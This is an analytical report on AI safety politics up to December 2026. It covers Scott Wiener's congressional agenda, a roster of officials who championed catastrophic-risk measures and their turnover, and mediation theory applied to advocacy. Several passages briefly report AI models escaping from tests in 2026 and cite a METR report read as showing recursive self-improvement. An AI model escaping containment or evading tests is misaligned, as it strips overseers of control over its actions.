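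A better test is whether Wiener will support measures that would restrict Anthropic, and so far he has. The day before his victory, the evaluation group METR published a report that many readers took as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement. Wiener called the report "very concerning" and has since said Congress should block recursive self-improvement. If he still holds that view once a bill reaches a committee, the charge of capture will look much weaker.

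Spending by the safety side has also caused disputes within the Democratic Party. When the Guardrails Alliance opposed some Democrats, their colleagues complained that this could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

### What the winners promise for January

Wiener wants Congress to take "very strong action" within its first 100 days, or by mid-April 2027. Lotz reported that at an event on 3 December, Wiener proposed banning recursive self-improvement until strong guardrails exist, if they ever do. He would also cap the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, and steer more of it towards consumer products and safety research.

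This goes well beyond Scott Wiener's campaign platform, which called for a federal regulator under civilian control and transparency rules based on SB 53. Developers would have to publish complete specifications of how they want their models to behave. They could remove real trade secrets, but the regulator could check what they had removed. Wiener also wanted minimum safety standards, which SB 53 lacks.

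After the election, he also backed audits, whistleblower protection, a required kill switch and Ro Khanna's proposal for a federal regulator. He opposes broad preemption of state laws, but in May he had told Mission Local (2026) that in an ideal world there would be "federal AI standards". The two positions are compatible if the federal standards set a minimum that states can exceed.

Other Democrats are making similar promises in less detail. Hashim wrote that some mentioned AI in their victory speeches, and *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the incoming class was already preparing a range of technology rules. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, partly because members now have less reason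 to fear Leading the Future.

That forecast may be too optimistic about Trump, who would have to sign the bill or have his veto overridden. Hashim thinks the defeat could make him more willing to sign, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, and it points out that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate. It favors a broad coalition, which would probably mean a weaker bill.

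Wiener will also have far less power than he had in Sacramento. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, pointed out that writing the first major state AI safety law doesn't guarantee a new member influence in Congress. Wiener says he will seek a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. Without that seat, he would depend on the existing committees his party's leaders assign him to and on senior members who already have their own bills. He said he was only "cautiously optimistic" about what Congress will do.

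## How many champions were still in office by December 2026

At least 38 officials, including Scott Wiener, championed policy on catastrophic AI risk between 2023 and 2026. On 6 December 2026, 27 of them still held the office they held then. Most of the officials who got a measure adopted have left that office, and most of the 27 who remain are legislators whose bills have not passed.

### The roster

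Everyone in the table authored, sponsored, convened or negotiated at least one measure against catastrophic risk. "Same office" means the same seat or post, so Rishi Sunak counts as having left even though he is still a member of Parliament. The table also includes Ben Buchanan and Elizabeth Kelly, who were appointed officials rather than politicians. Peter Kyle has the weakest claim to inclusion because he promised a bill but never published one.

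| Champion | Qualifying work | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | | |
| Rishi Sunak, prime minister | Bletchley summit, AI Safety Institute | Lost office in July 2024; still an MP; advises Microsoft and Anthropic |
| Michelle Donelan, science secretary | Bletchley summit, AI Safety Institute | Lost her seat in July 2024 |
| Peter Kyle, science secretary | Planned frontier AI bill | Changed jobs in 2025, left government in July 2026; still an MP |
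| Liam Byrne, MP | Committee's plan for AI law | Same office |
| Alex Sobel, MP | Superintelligence bill | Same office |
| **European Union** | | |
| Brando Benifei, MEP | AI Act | Same office |
| Dragoş Tudorache, MEP | AI Act | Did not stand in 2024 |
| Thierry Breton, commissioner | AI Act | Resigned in September 2024 |
| Carme Artigas, Spanish secretary of state | AI Act | Left government soon after the December 2023 deal |
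| **US executives** | | |
| Joe Biden, president | Executive Order 14110 | Retired in January 2025 |
| Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary | US AI Safety Institute | Left with Biden |
| Ben Buchanan, White House adviser | Executive Order 14110 | Left with Biden |
| Elizabeth Kelly, institute director | US AI Safety Institute | Left in February 2025; joined Anthropic |
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | 2026 safety plan | Leaving in January because of term limits |
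| **US senators** | | |
| Chuck Schumer | AI forums | Same seat; majority leader from January |
| Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young | AI forums | Same office |
| Mitt Romney | 2024 extreme-risk bill | Retired in January 2025 |
| Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King, Maggie Hassan | 2024 extreme-risk bill | Same office |
| Richard Blumenthal, Josh Hawley | Licensing framework, S. 2938 | Same office |
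| Bernie Sanders | Superintelligence ban | Same office |
| **US House members** | | |
| Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | FRONTIER Act | Same office; re-elected |
| Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Scott Peters, Suhas Subramanyam | FRONTIER Act | Same office; re-elected |
| Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | "Kill switch" bill | Same office; re-elected |
| Greg Casar | Superintelligence ban | Same office; re-elected |
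| **US state legislators** | | |
| Scott Wiener, California | SB 1047, SB 53 | Leaving in January for the US House |
| Alex Bores, New York | RAISE Act | Lost a congressional primary; Assembly term ends on 31 December |
| Andrew Gounardes, New York | RAISE Act | Same office |

Some politicians also changed position while in office. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but later proposed stricter rules than it contained. Obernolte at first supported only a moratorium on state laws, then wrote federal safety duties. Kyle moved away from regulation by letting his own bill be delayed.

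Others may have moved on to different subjects. Four of the five senators behind the 2024 extreme-risk bill still serve, but Solender's account of bipartisan AI work in September 2026 centred on three other pairs: Hawley and Blumenthal, Lieu and Moran, and Trahan and Obernolte.

### Executives left, legislators stayed

Of the 38 champions, 27 (71%) were still in office in December 2026. The share varied widely between countries, mostly because champions held different kinds of office in different countries.

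| Still in office | Legislators | Executives | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| **European Union** | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| **United States** | 23 of 24 | 1 of 5 | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| **All** | 26 of 28 (93%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |

Newsom is the only executive still in office, and his term ends in early January. Wiener and Bores will also have left their state seats by then, which will reduce the number still in the same office to 24 of 38 (63%) if nobody else leaves. Wiener will be the only one of the 38 to have moved to a higher elected office.

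Part of the gap between legislators and executives comes from timing. Fifteen of the 38 champions took up the subject in 2025 or 2026, and all but one of those were legislators. All 15 are still in office, but they have had little time to leave. The gap remains among those who started in 2023 or 2024, with 12 of the 14 legislators still in office and none of the nine executives.

The newcomers are also the reason more champions are in office than three years ago. Seventeen people on the roster had started by the end of 2023. Since then, 21 have joined and 11 have left.

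### Compared with ordinary turnover

Champions seem to leave at about the same rate as other people in the same jobs.

By December 2026, 16 of the 100 US senators serving at the end of 2023 had left the Senate. Of the 11 senators on the roster who took up AI risk in 2023 or 2024, only Romney had left. The group of 11 is too small for this difference to be meaningful.

All nine House champions won re-election. About a quarter of the members who served in 2026 will not return in January, counting retirements, resignations and defeats. At that rate, two or three of the nine would have left. The difference probably has little to do with AI. Members who are about to retire have less reason to start a major bill, so those who introduce one in an election year are more likely than most to be staying.

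British ministers rarely last long. *Andy Burnham's cabinet* (Mahmood, 2026) describes Burnham as the country's sixth prime minister in a decade. The five before him averaged about two years each, and Sunak served 20 months. The science department opened in February 2023 and had three secretaries in its first three and a half years. Donelan served about 17 months, Kyle 14 and Liz Kendall ten.

Kyle had already moved to the business department when Burnham dismissed him in July 2026. The Irish Times' *Andy Burnham wastes no time in purging his government of Starmer allies* (2026) describes many other dismissals, and the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, among the first to leave. AI policy was probably not the reason for Kyle's dismissal, since Deccan Chronicle's *UK PM Burnham Rewards AI Minister With Cabinet Role* (2026) reports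 that Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a cabinet role in the same reshuffle.

The European Parliament replaces roughly half its members at each election, so it is unsurprising that one of the AI Act's two co-rapporteurs stayed and the other left. Breton's departure was more unusual, because he resigned weeks before his term ended, after Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked France to nominate somebody else. The two had clashed for years over many issues besides AI.

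Biden's appointees had no realistic chance of staying under President Trump. Champions in executive office can expect to have only a few years there, and appointees may have less than one presidential term.

### The Democratic wave spared the Republican sponsors

By 12 November, Democrats had taken 44 House seats and eight Senate seats from Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Key midterm election results* (2026). They later took a ninth Senate seat. None of these seats had belonged to a Republican on the roster.

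Four of the House champions are Republicans: Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin and Nathaniel Moran. Obernolte's reelection stands out most because California will have only four Republicans in Congress, its smallest Republican delegation in 90 years (Miller 2026, *5 races that changed the face of California’s congressional delegation*). He won in the 23rd District (VoteWiser, *Republican Jay Obernolte wins reelection to U.S. House*).

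These results don't show that voters rewarded Republicans for working on AI safety. Of the roughly 177 Republican House members on the November ballot, 36 lost, or about one in five. If each of the four champions had faced that average risk, the chance of all four winning would have been about 41% (0.8⁴). This is only a rough guide, because their real chances depended on their districts.

In the Senate, Rounds was the only Republican champion on the ballot in 2026, and he won. Hawley, Young and Jerry Moran were not up for re-election that year.

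But the wave will change what these people can do. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair and with it the power to call hearings, and Obernolte will need Democratic leaders to schedule his bills. Lieu is better placed. Solender reported that Lieu had privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, which they now have.

Schumer gains the most. On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose him as majority leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland (Sprunt 2026, *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader*), so he will again control the Senate's schedule, as he did in 2023 and 2024. His leadership team includes Sanders as chair of outreach (Stanton 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). Stanton describes Schumer as the more moderate choice and notes that Van Hollen wanted to change how the filibuster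 works. Schumer's victory therefore makes Democrats less likely to weaken the 60-vote rule to pass an AI bill.

### How much depends on who counts

The 71% figure should not be quoted without saying who is on the list. Some reasonable alternatives give very different answers.

| Who counts | Still in office | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full roster | 27 of 38 | 71% |
| Only people whose measures governments or legislatures adopted | 4 of 13 | 31% |
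| Only people who started in 2023 | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| Roster without the four forum organisers and the four junior sponsors of the FRONTIER Act | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| Roster, with backbench MPs Sunak and Kyle counted as still in office | 29 of 38 | 76% |
| Roster plus ten borderline cases | 37 of 48 | 77% |

The ten borderline cases are President Trump; Senators Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar, Warner and Kennedy; Representative Ro Khanna; and the state legislators Jordan Wright, Jerry McNerney and Josh Becker. Some have a good claim to be champions, but nearly all came to the subject recently and all ten are still in office, so adding them raises the percentage but doesn't help measure how long champions last. The same is true of most sponsors in Illinois and other states, whom the roster also omits.

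The lowest figure is the most worrying for advocates, because far fewer officeholders have experience of getting a catastrophic-risk measure through than the size of the roster suggests. Only 13 people on the roster had a leading part in a measure that a government or legislature adopted, and just four of them, Benifei, Wiener, Bores and Gounardes, were still in office on 6 December. In January only Benifei and Gounardes will hold the same seats, though Wiener will be in Congress.

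### Measures that outlived their champions

| Measure | Champions gone | Champions still in office | Status of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Sunak, Donelan | None | Never withdrawn, but later summits dropped its theme |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Sunak, Donelan | None | Operating under a new name |
| Executive Order 14110 | Biden, Buchanan | None | Rescinded |
| US AI Safety Institute | Raimondo, Kelly | None | Operating under a new name |
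| AI Act's systemic-risk rules | Tudorache, Breton, Artigas | Benifei | In force |
| SB 53 | None | Wiener, until January | In force |
| RAISE Act | None | Gounardes; Bores until 31 December | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

All three measures with a champion still in office are standing, compared with two of the four whose champions have all left office. Having a champion in office may have protected the three, but they are also the only statutes in the table, and two of them are the newest measures. Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations.

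Trump's victory removed Biden's party from the White House and put an opponent of Biden's order there, so the champion's departure and the measure's end had the same cause. Power also changed parties in Britain, but Labour liked the institute it inherited. The successor's attitude seems to have mattered more to whether a measure survived than the founder's absence.

The record of individual champions is better than the high turnover among executives suggests. Of the eleven who have left office, seven had a measure adopted that still stands, if Sunak and Donelan are credited with the institute rather than the declaration. Biden and Buchanan's order was cancelled, and Romney and Kyle never had a measure adopted. Of the 27 still in office, 23 have not had one adopted either.

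A clearer test of how much a champion's presence matters will begin in January, when Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will no longer be in Sacramento. If legislators then weaken the law, that will be some evidence that his presence had protected it. The incoming governor has promised to strengthen it, and if legislators do so, a sympathetic governor will have mattered more than the law's original champion.

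### From office to AI companies

At least two of the 11 who left went on to work for a developer of frontier models, and both went to Anthropic.

In October 2025 Sunak became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and to Microsoft, which builds its own models and is a major investor in OpenAI. He said he would advise on strategy and world affairs and give his pay to a charity he founded with his wife.

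Former British ministers had to consult a watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, before taking jobs within two years of leaving office. It told Sunak not to lobby the government for either company during those two years, not to use privileged information from his time in office, and not to advise on government contracts. It warned that people could see the appointments as giving the companies unfair access and influence. The committee had no power to block a job or punish a breach. The government closed it later that month and gave its work to other bodies.

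The two-year conditions attached to Sunak's former office ended in July 2026. He is still an MP, so parliamentary rules forbid him to lobby for pay. Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence in September, and ministers spent the autumn deciding whether to regulate Sunak's employers.

Critics of such appointments worry about what officials do in office as well as afterwards. A prime minister who hopes to work with AI companies later has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and Sunak chose voluntary testing over a law. There is no public evidence that he had a job in mind, and almost two years passed between the summit and his appointments. Many people with no ties to industry shared his stated reasons for waiting to legislate. But the suspicion is hard to disprove, and it helps opponents dismiss the voluntary system he left behind.

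Kelly's case is closer to the usual idea of a revolving door. Her institute had agreed to test Anthropic's models, and within months of leaving government she joined the company to lead work on socially beneficial uses of those models. US law permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer to the government on specific matters they personally worked on. Senior officials are also barred from lobbying their old agency for one year. Neither rule stops a company from hiring former officials or learning from their experience.

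Anthropic also hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. Republicans who accuse the company of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit have pointed to its hiring of Biden officials. The hires are consistent with that accusation, but also with the simpler explanation that Anthropic wanted some of the few people who understand both frontier models and government.

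AI companies also recruit politicians who weren't champions. In December 2025, OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British chancellor with no particular record on catastrophic risk. Another example is Cédric O, a former French minister who advises Mistral.

### Losing the staff as well

When a politician leaves office, the people who know how a policy works can also leave. The US institute was especially vulnerable because it was new, and federal agencies can dismiss recent hires more easily than established staff. In February 2025, news organisations reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, might cut up to 500 recent hires. NIST's eventual cuts were much smaller, but the institute had already lost its first director.

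The British institute kept its technical staff through two changes of prime minister and regained some political experience when Sunak's former adviser Henry de Zoete became one of its directors.

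## What mediation theory predicts for advocates, checked against the record

Of the seven main measures against catastrophic AI risk, five still stood in December 2026, although most of the officials behind them had left office. Political mediation theory led to three predictions about how officials win such measures and what makes them last. The prediction about hostile gatekeepers held up fairly well, but the other two need changes before an advocate could rely on them.

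### Friendly governments

Mediation theory predicts that briefings, reports and open letters are enough to win policy when the executive and the bureaucracy are both friendly. Britain in 2023 fits this prediction best. A few advisers and company heads persuaded Rishi Sunak, and within months the country had hosted a summit and set up a testing institute.

Britain under Labour fits the theory worst. Labour promised a frontier AI law and had capable officials and plenty of briefings from ControlAI, but after more than two years it has not introduced a bill.

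Saying that Labour ministers were never friendly to a law would make the prediction impossible to disprove, because any government that did nothing could be called unfriendly afterwards. It makes more sense to ask which measures officials are friendly to. Sunak's institute needed no vote and upset none of the companies, while a statute would have taken up parliamentary time and risked a quarrel with President Trump. The prediction works for things officials can do with their existing powers and money, but it is unreliable for anything that needs a new law.

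### Hostile gatekeepers

Under mediation theory, a lone legislative ally who faces an unfriendly gatekeeper should win attention or weakened provisions, but not a strong law. The clearest example is New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul almost entirely rewrote.

The EU's AI Act fits mediation theory worst, because its co-rapporteurs won binding rules that three large governments opposed. However, they had Parliament's support, so they were not lone allies.

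No strong bill has become law intact when the governor opposed it. This only modestly supports the prediction, because most ambitious bills on any subject fail or pass in a weaker form.

The theory is worse at explaining why gatekeepers change their minds. It predicts that they give way when somebody makes blocking a bill politically damaging. But Gavin Newsom, who changed his position more than any other gatekeeper, did so in his last months as governor, after AI models had escaped from tests.

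### Statutes and institutes

Under mediation theory, gains should last when legislators write them into a statute and assign an agency to carry them out. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules fit this prediction best, since the 2026 omnibus left them unchanged, while President Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months. The state laws provide little evidence so far, because SB 53 has been in force for only a year and the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect.

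The British institute fits the theory worst, since it outlasted its founders without a statute, as did its American counterpart. Being useful to the founders' successors seems to protect an agency about as well as a statute does, but it doesn't give the agency any powers.

### Scoring Washington on the five conditions

The table applies the five conditions from Amenta and colleagues to a far-reaching goal, a federal law strong enough to stop a dangerous release.

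| Condition | Mid-2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Favourable partisan context** | No. Republicans held the White House and Congress, and the House had voted to block state AI laws | Partly. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Trump keeps his veto |
| **Issue already on the agenda** | No. Congress was debating whether to stop states from regulating AI | Yes. Members have put forward three serious frontier bills |
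| **High organisation and mobilisation** | No. Groups were small and short of money | Partly. Coalitions are broader, but turnout is low |
| **Credible claims to elites and the public** | Partly. Eminent scientists had warned of disaster but had few incidents to point to | Yes. Models have escaped from tests, and company staff are giving the warnings |
| **Plausible assertive action** | No. Advocates had no comparable electoral force | Yes. Groups that favour regulation outspent the industry's side |

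The organisation score for 2025 is easy to defend. The Center for AI Policy existed to persuade Congress to pass strong safety legislation, and its director, Green-Lowe, told potential donors it would have to shut down unless it raised money within 30 days.

Trump is one reason the partisan score for 2026 is only "partly". Another is that Democrats won with little consensus on AI, as Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* The parties may also differ less than the change of control suggests. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety and regulation and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

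Not everyone in Washington finds the claims credible. The senior Democrat on one House committee said of Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, "I think he's wrong" (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

The score for assertive action rests on figures in Gage (2026), *The AI factions*. Groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million through super PACs, against $27.9 million on the industry's side. Two of them, Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance, spent against ten candidates between them, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both targeted. All ten lost. Nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from the effect of the national swing. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, is a California Democrat, so a swing towards Democrats can't explain his defeat.

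This condition requires only a plausible threat, so the actual effect of the money may not matter much. A member of Congress who believes the spending beat Husted has a reason to be careful.

Amenta and colleagues expect a challenger to need all five conditions, and two were still not fully met in December 2026. The theory therefore predicts attention and fairly modest laws in 2027. Shakeel Hashim makes a much bolder forecast of mandatory testing and government approval within months. If Congress passes such a law while the movement stays small, the theory will have been wrong about how much this issue needs mass membership.

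### Is there a movement yet?

Mediation theory may not suit this subject, because it concerns groups that mobilise ordinary citizens. Sunak's advisers, Newsom's expert panel, Anthropic and the donors behind the super PACs did not do this.

In June 2025, roughly 60 people joined a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful models, had organised it. Crowds were often larger in 2026, but growth was uneven:

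- PauseAI's American branch drew close to 100 people to the Capitol on 13 April, according to Felix De Simone, in *A future worth fighting for*.
- Hundreds marched to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July, as Hunter (2026) reported in *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco*.
- Only about two dozen protested in the same city on 17 September, days after Coxon's warning, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.
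- About 1,000 attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November, and hundreds marched through London on 5 December with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

The most ambitious American attempt was a walkout on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had launched its organiser, Irreplaceable, in August. Irreplaceable held rallies in 50 cities and campuses, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) put the San Francisco turnout at about two dozen. Dozens of students took part at one college near New York City, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026).

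The walkout had about one site for every nine congressional districts, far below the 30 Townsend clubs per district that counted as mobilisation in the 1930s.

Contact with representatives is growing from a similarly low base. Dozens of people from 18 states met their members of Congress around the April rally. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition to Senate leaders, gathered 29,455 signatures. Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a letter that people could send to Congress by text message, had 1,577 signers, fewer than four per House district. Coxon's post had more than 70 million views, according to the same letter, so a large audience produced very little of the pressure that legislators count.

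Some advocates are trying to close that gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive to reach the public through sponsored posts and influencers, including an eight-week fellowship for people who make online videos. Irreplaceable's allies are a better sign of organisation than online followers, who aren't members. The partners listed in its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, which have supporters in many districts that specialist AI groups have never reached.

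On the right, Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, leads Humans First, a group campaigning for careful AI regulation. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement has long funded AI safety work, had started the group. If they had, it would embarrass the group, but whether ordinary conservatives keep taking part matters more for mediation theory.

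The movement that existed by December 2026 was small, and it arrived too late to explain the Bletchley summit, the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so mediation theory applies to those only by analogy. Amenta and colleagues acknowledge that movements would rarely matter much if other things could replace mobilisation. On AI, access to officials, donors' money and frightening events have each replaced it at times.

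### Four other explanations

**Events and insiders' warnings.** Solender reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days of Coxon's post on 8 September. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. No petition or protest had drawn a comparable response. But the warnings led to no federal law, and many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027. Attention to AI safety had also been rising in Washington since the spring, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

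Division within the industry is probably the best explanation for why some state bills became law. Most large developers opposed SB 1047, which failed, while at least some backed SB 53 and the Illinois law, which passed. Division also helps explain why the three state laws are weak, since none of them lets officials stop a release. By October 2026 the industry's main super PAC was struggling to raise money. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had reported no new donations for the previous quarter.

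Polls have found majorities in favour of AI regulation since 2023, but Congress has passed no frontier law in that time, so public opinion alone can't explain much. How strong that opinion appears also depends on how the question is asked. In the midterm poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but fewer than 0.5% named either when a New York Times/Siena poll asked for their most important issue in their own words, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Opposition is firmer when the issue is local. Newsweek cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

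**A partisan wave with other causes.** Exit polls pointed mainly to causes other than AI, as Newton (2026) wrote in *The AI backlash needs a plan*. Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were AI boosters, but this means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who won were boosters too. Democrats thought the issue would help them. Candidates in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The wave changes what can pass in 2027, but it came too late to explain anything enacted before then.

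Events best explain the timing in 2026, but mediation theory can explain why one frontier AI bill passed in Illinois and another died in Utah in the same year. Neither events nor the industry's divisions explain that difference.

### What this means for advocates

Briefing a friendly official is enough when that official can act alone. In that case, advocates should ask for something that needs no vote, such as a testing team, and ask early, because few executives stay in office long.

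Electoral pressure is worthwhile when a gatekeeper is hostile or indifferent and could lose an election. This describes congressional leaders whose majority depends on a few close seats. Trump cannot run again, so advocates need instead to find people he listens to or Republicans who are worried about 2028.

The choice of target also matters. Pressing an ally such as Lori Trahan is risky, and attacks can make their target famous. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Alex Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. He finished second.

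Weakening a bill to get it passed makes sense when the gatekeeper can kill it and legislators can later build on what remains. New York's sponsors gave up their ban on unsafe models but gained an office that can write regulations. Within a year they had proposed giving the office more power. A trade that blocks later improvements, such as the permanent override of state laws in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, is much worse.

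Advocates should also fight harder over definitions, such as the one that exempted the escapes of July 2026 from California's reporting rule.

Advocates should seek both statutes and agencies, but an agency doesn't have to wait for a statute. Officials can set one up quickly and make it useful before the government changes. They need a statute for powers that companies won't grant voluntarily, such as guaranteed access to models or the ability to halt a release. In Washington, giving the government's existing testing centre a basis in law is a smaller request than creating a licensing system. According to Amenta and colleagues, smaller changes seem to require fewer favourable conditions.

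### Work with the companies or campaign against them?

AI safety groups disagree about how to treat AI companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the choice as either persuading developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities or keeping those considered most responsible in the lead. Supporters of the second approach reason that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better for a cautious company to build it first and show governments which rules are workable.

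Public First is on relatively good terms with part of the industry. Gage reports that Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million, twice what its leader, Brad Carson, had mentioned earlier. Gage writes that the network believes advanced AI could be catastrophic, frontier companies need binding rules now, and both parties have to take responsibility for the issue. It therefore backs both Republicans and Democrats. After the midterms, Carson said, "We showed our might."

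PauseAI's supporters want an international treaty to pause development, and at the Capitol De Simone told them, "Enough is enough." Irreplaceable wants "the people to determine the future of AI, not big tech CEOs". In this view, a company that warns of extinction while building more powerful models is part of the problem, and its money goes toward slowing the race rather than pausing it.

The Guardrails Alliance wants to punish politicians who side with the industry. "Our goal is to make AI money politically toxic," it said after the election. Gage classes it with the AI populists, who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. The Future of Life Institute interpreted the results similarly. Kleinman (2026), in *The pro-human movement is winning*, wrote that voters had rebuked candidates who "took money from Silicon Valley". That claim is hard to reconcile with the victory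 of Scott Wiener, whom Anthropic's allies had supported.

The research offers some support for both protest and lobbying. Amenta and colleagues cite studies in which movements with a variety of tactics and organisations made more political gains. They also advise movement leaders to change their recruiting message when they address policymakers, or to leave the lobbying to someone else. PauseAI could hold large protests while Public First negotiates over a bill's wording.

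That division of labour breaks down over money. If the Guardrails Alliance succeeds in making AI money a political liability, it will hurt candidates who accept help from Anthropic's allies as well as those backed by OpenAI's president. Bores faced this problem when his rivals called him a pawn.
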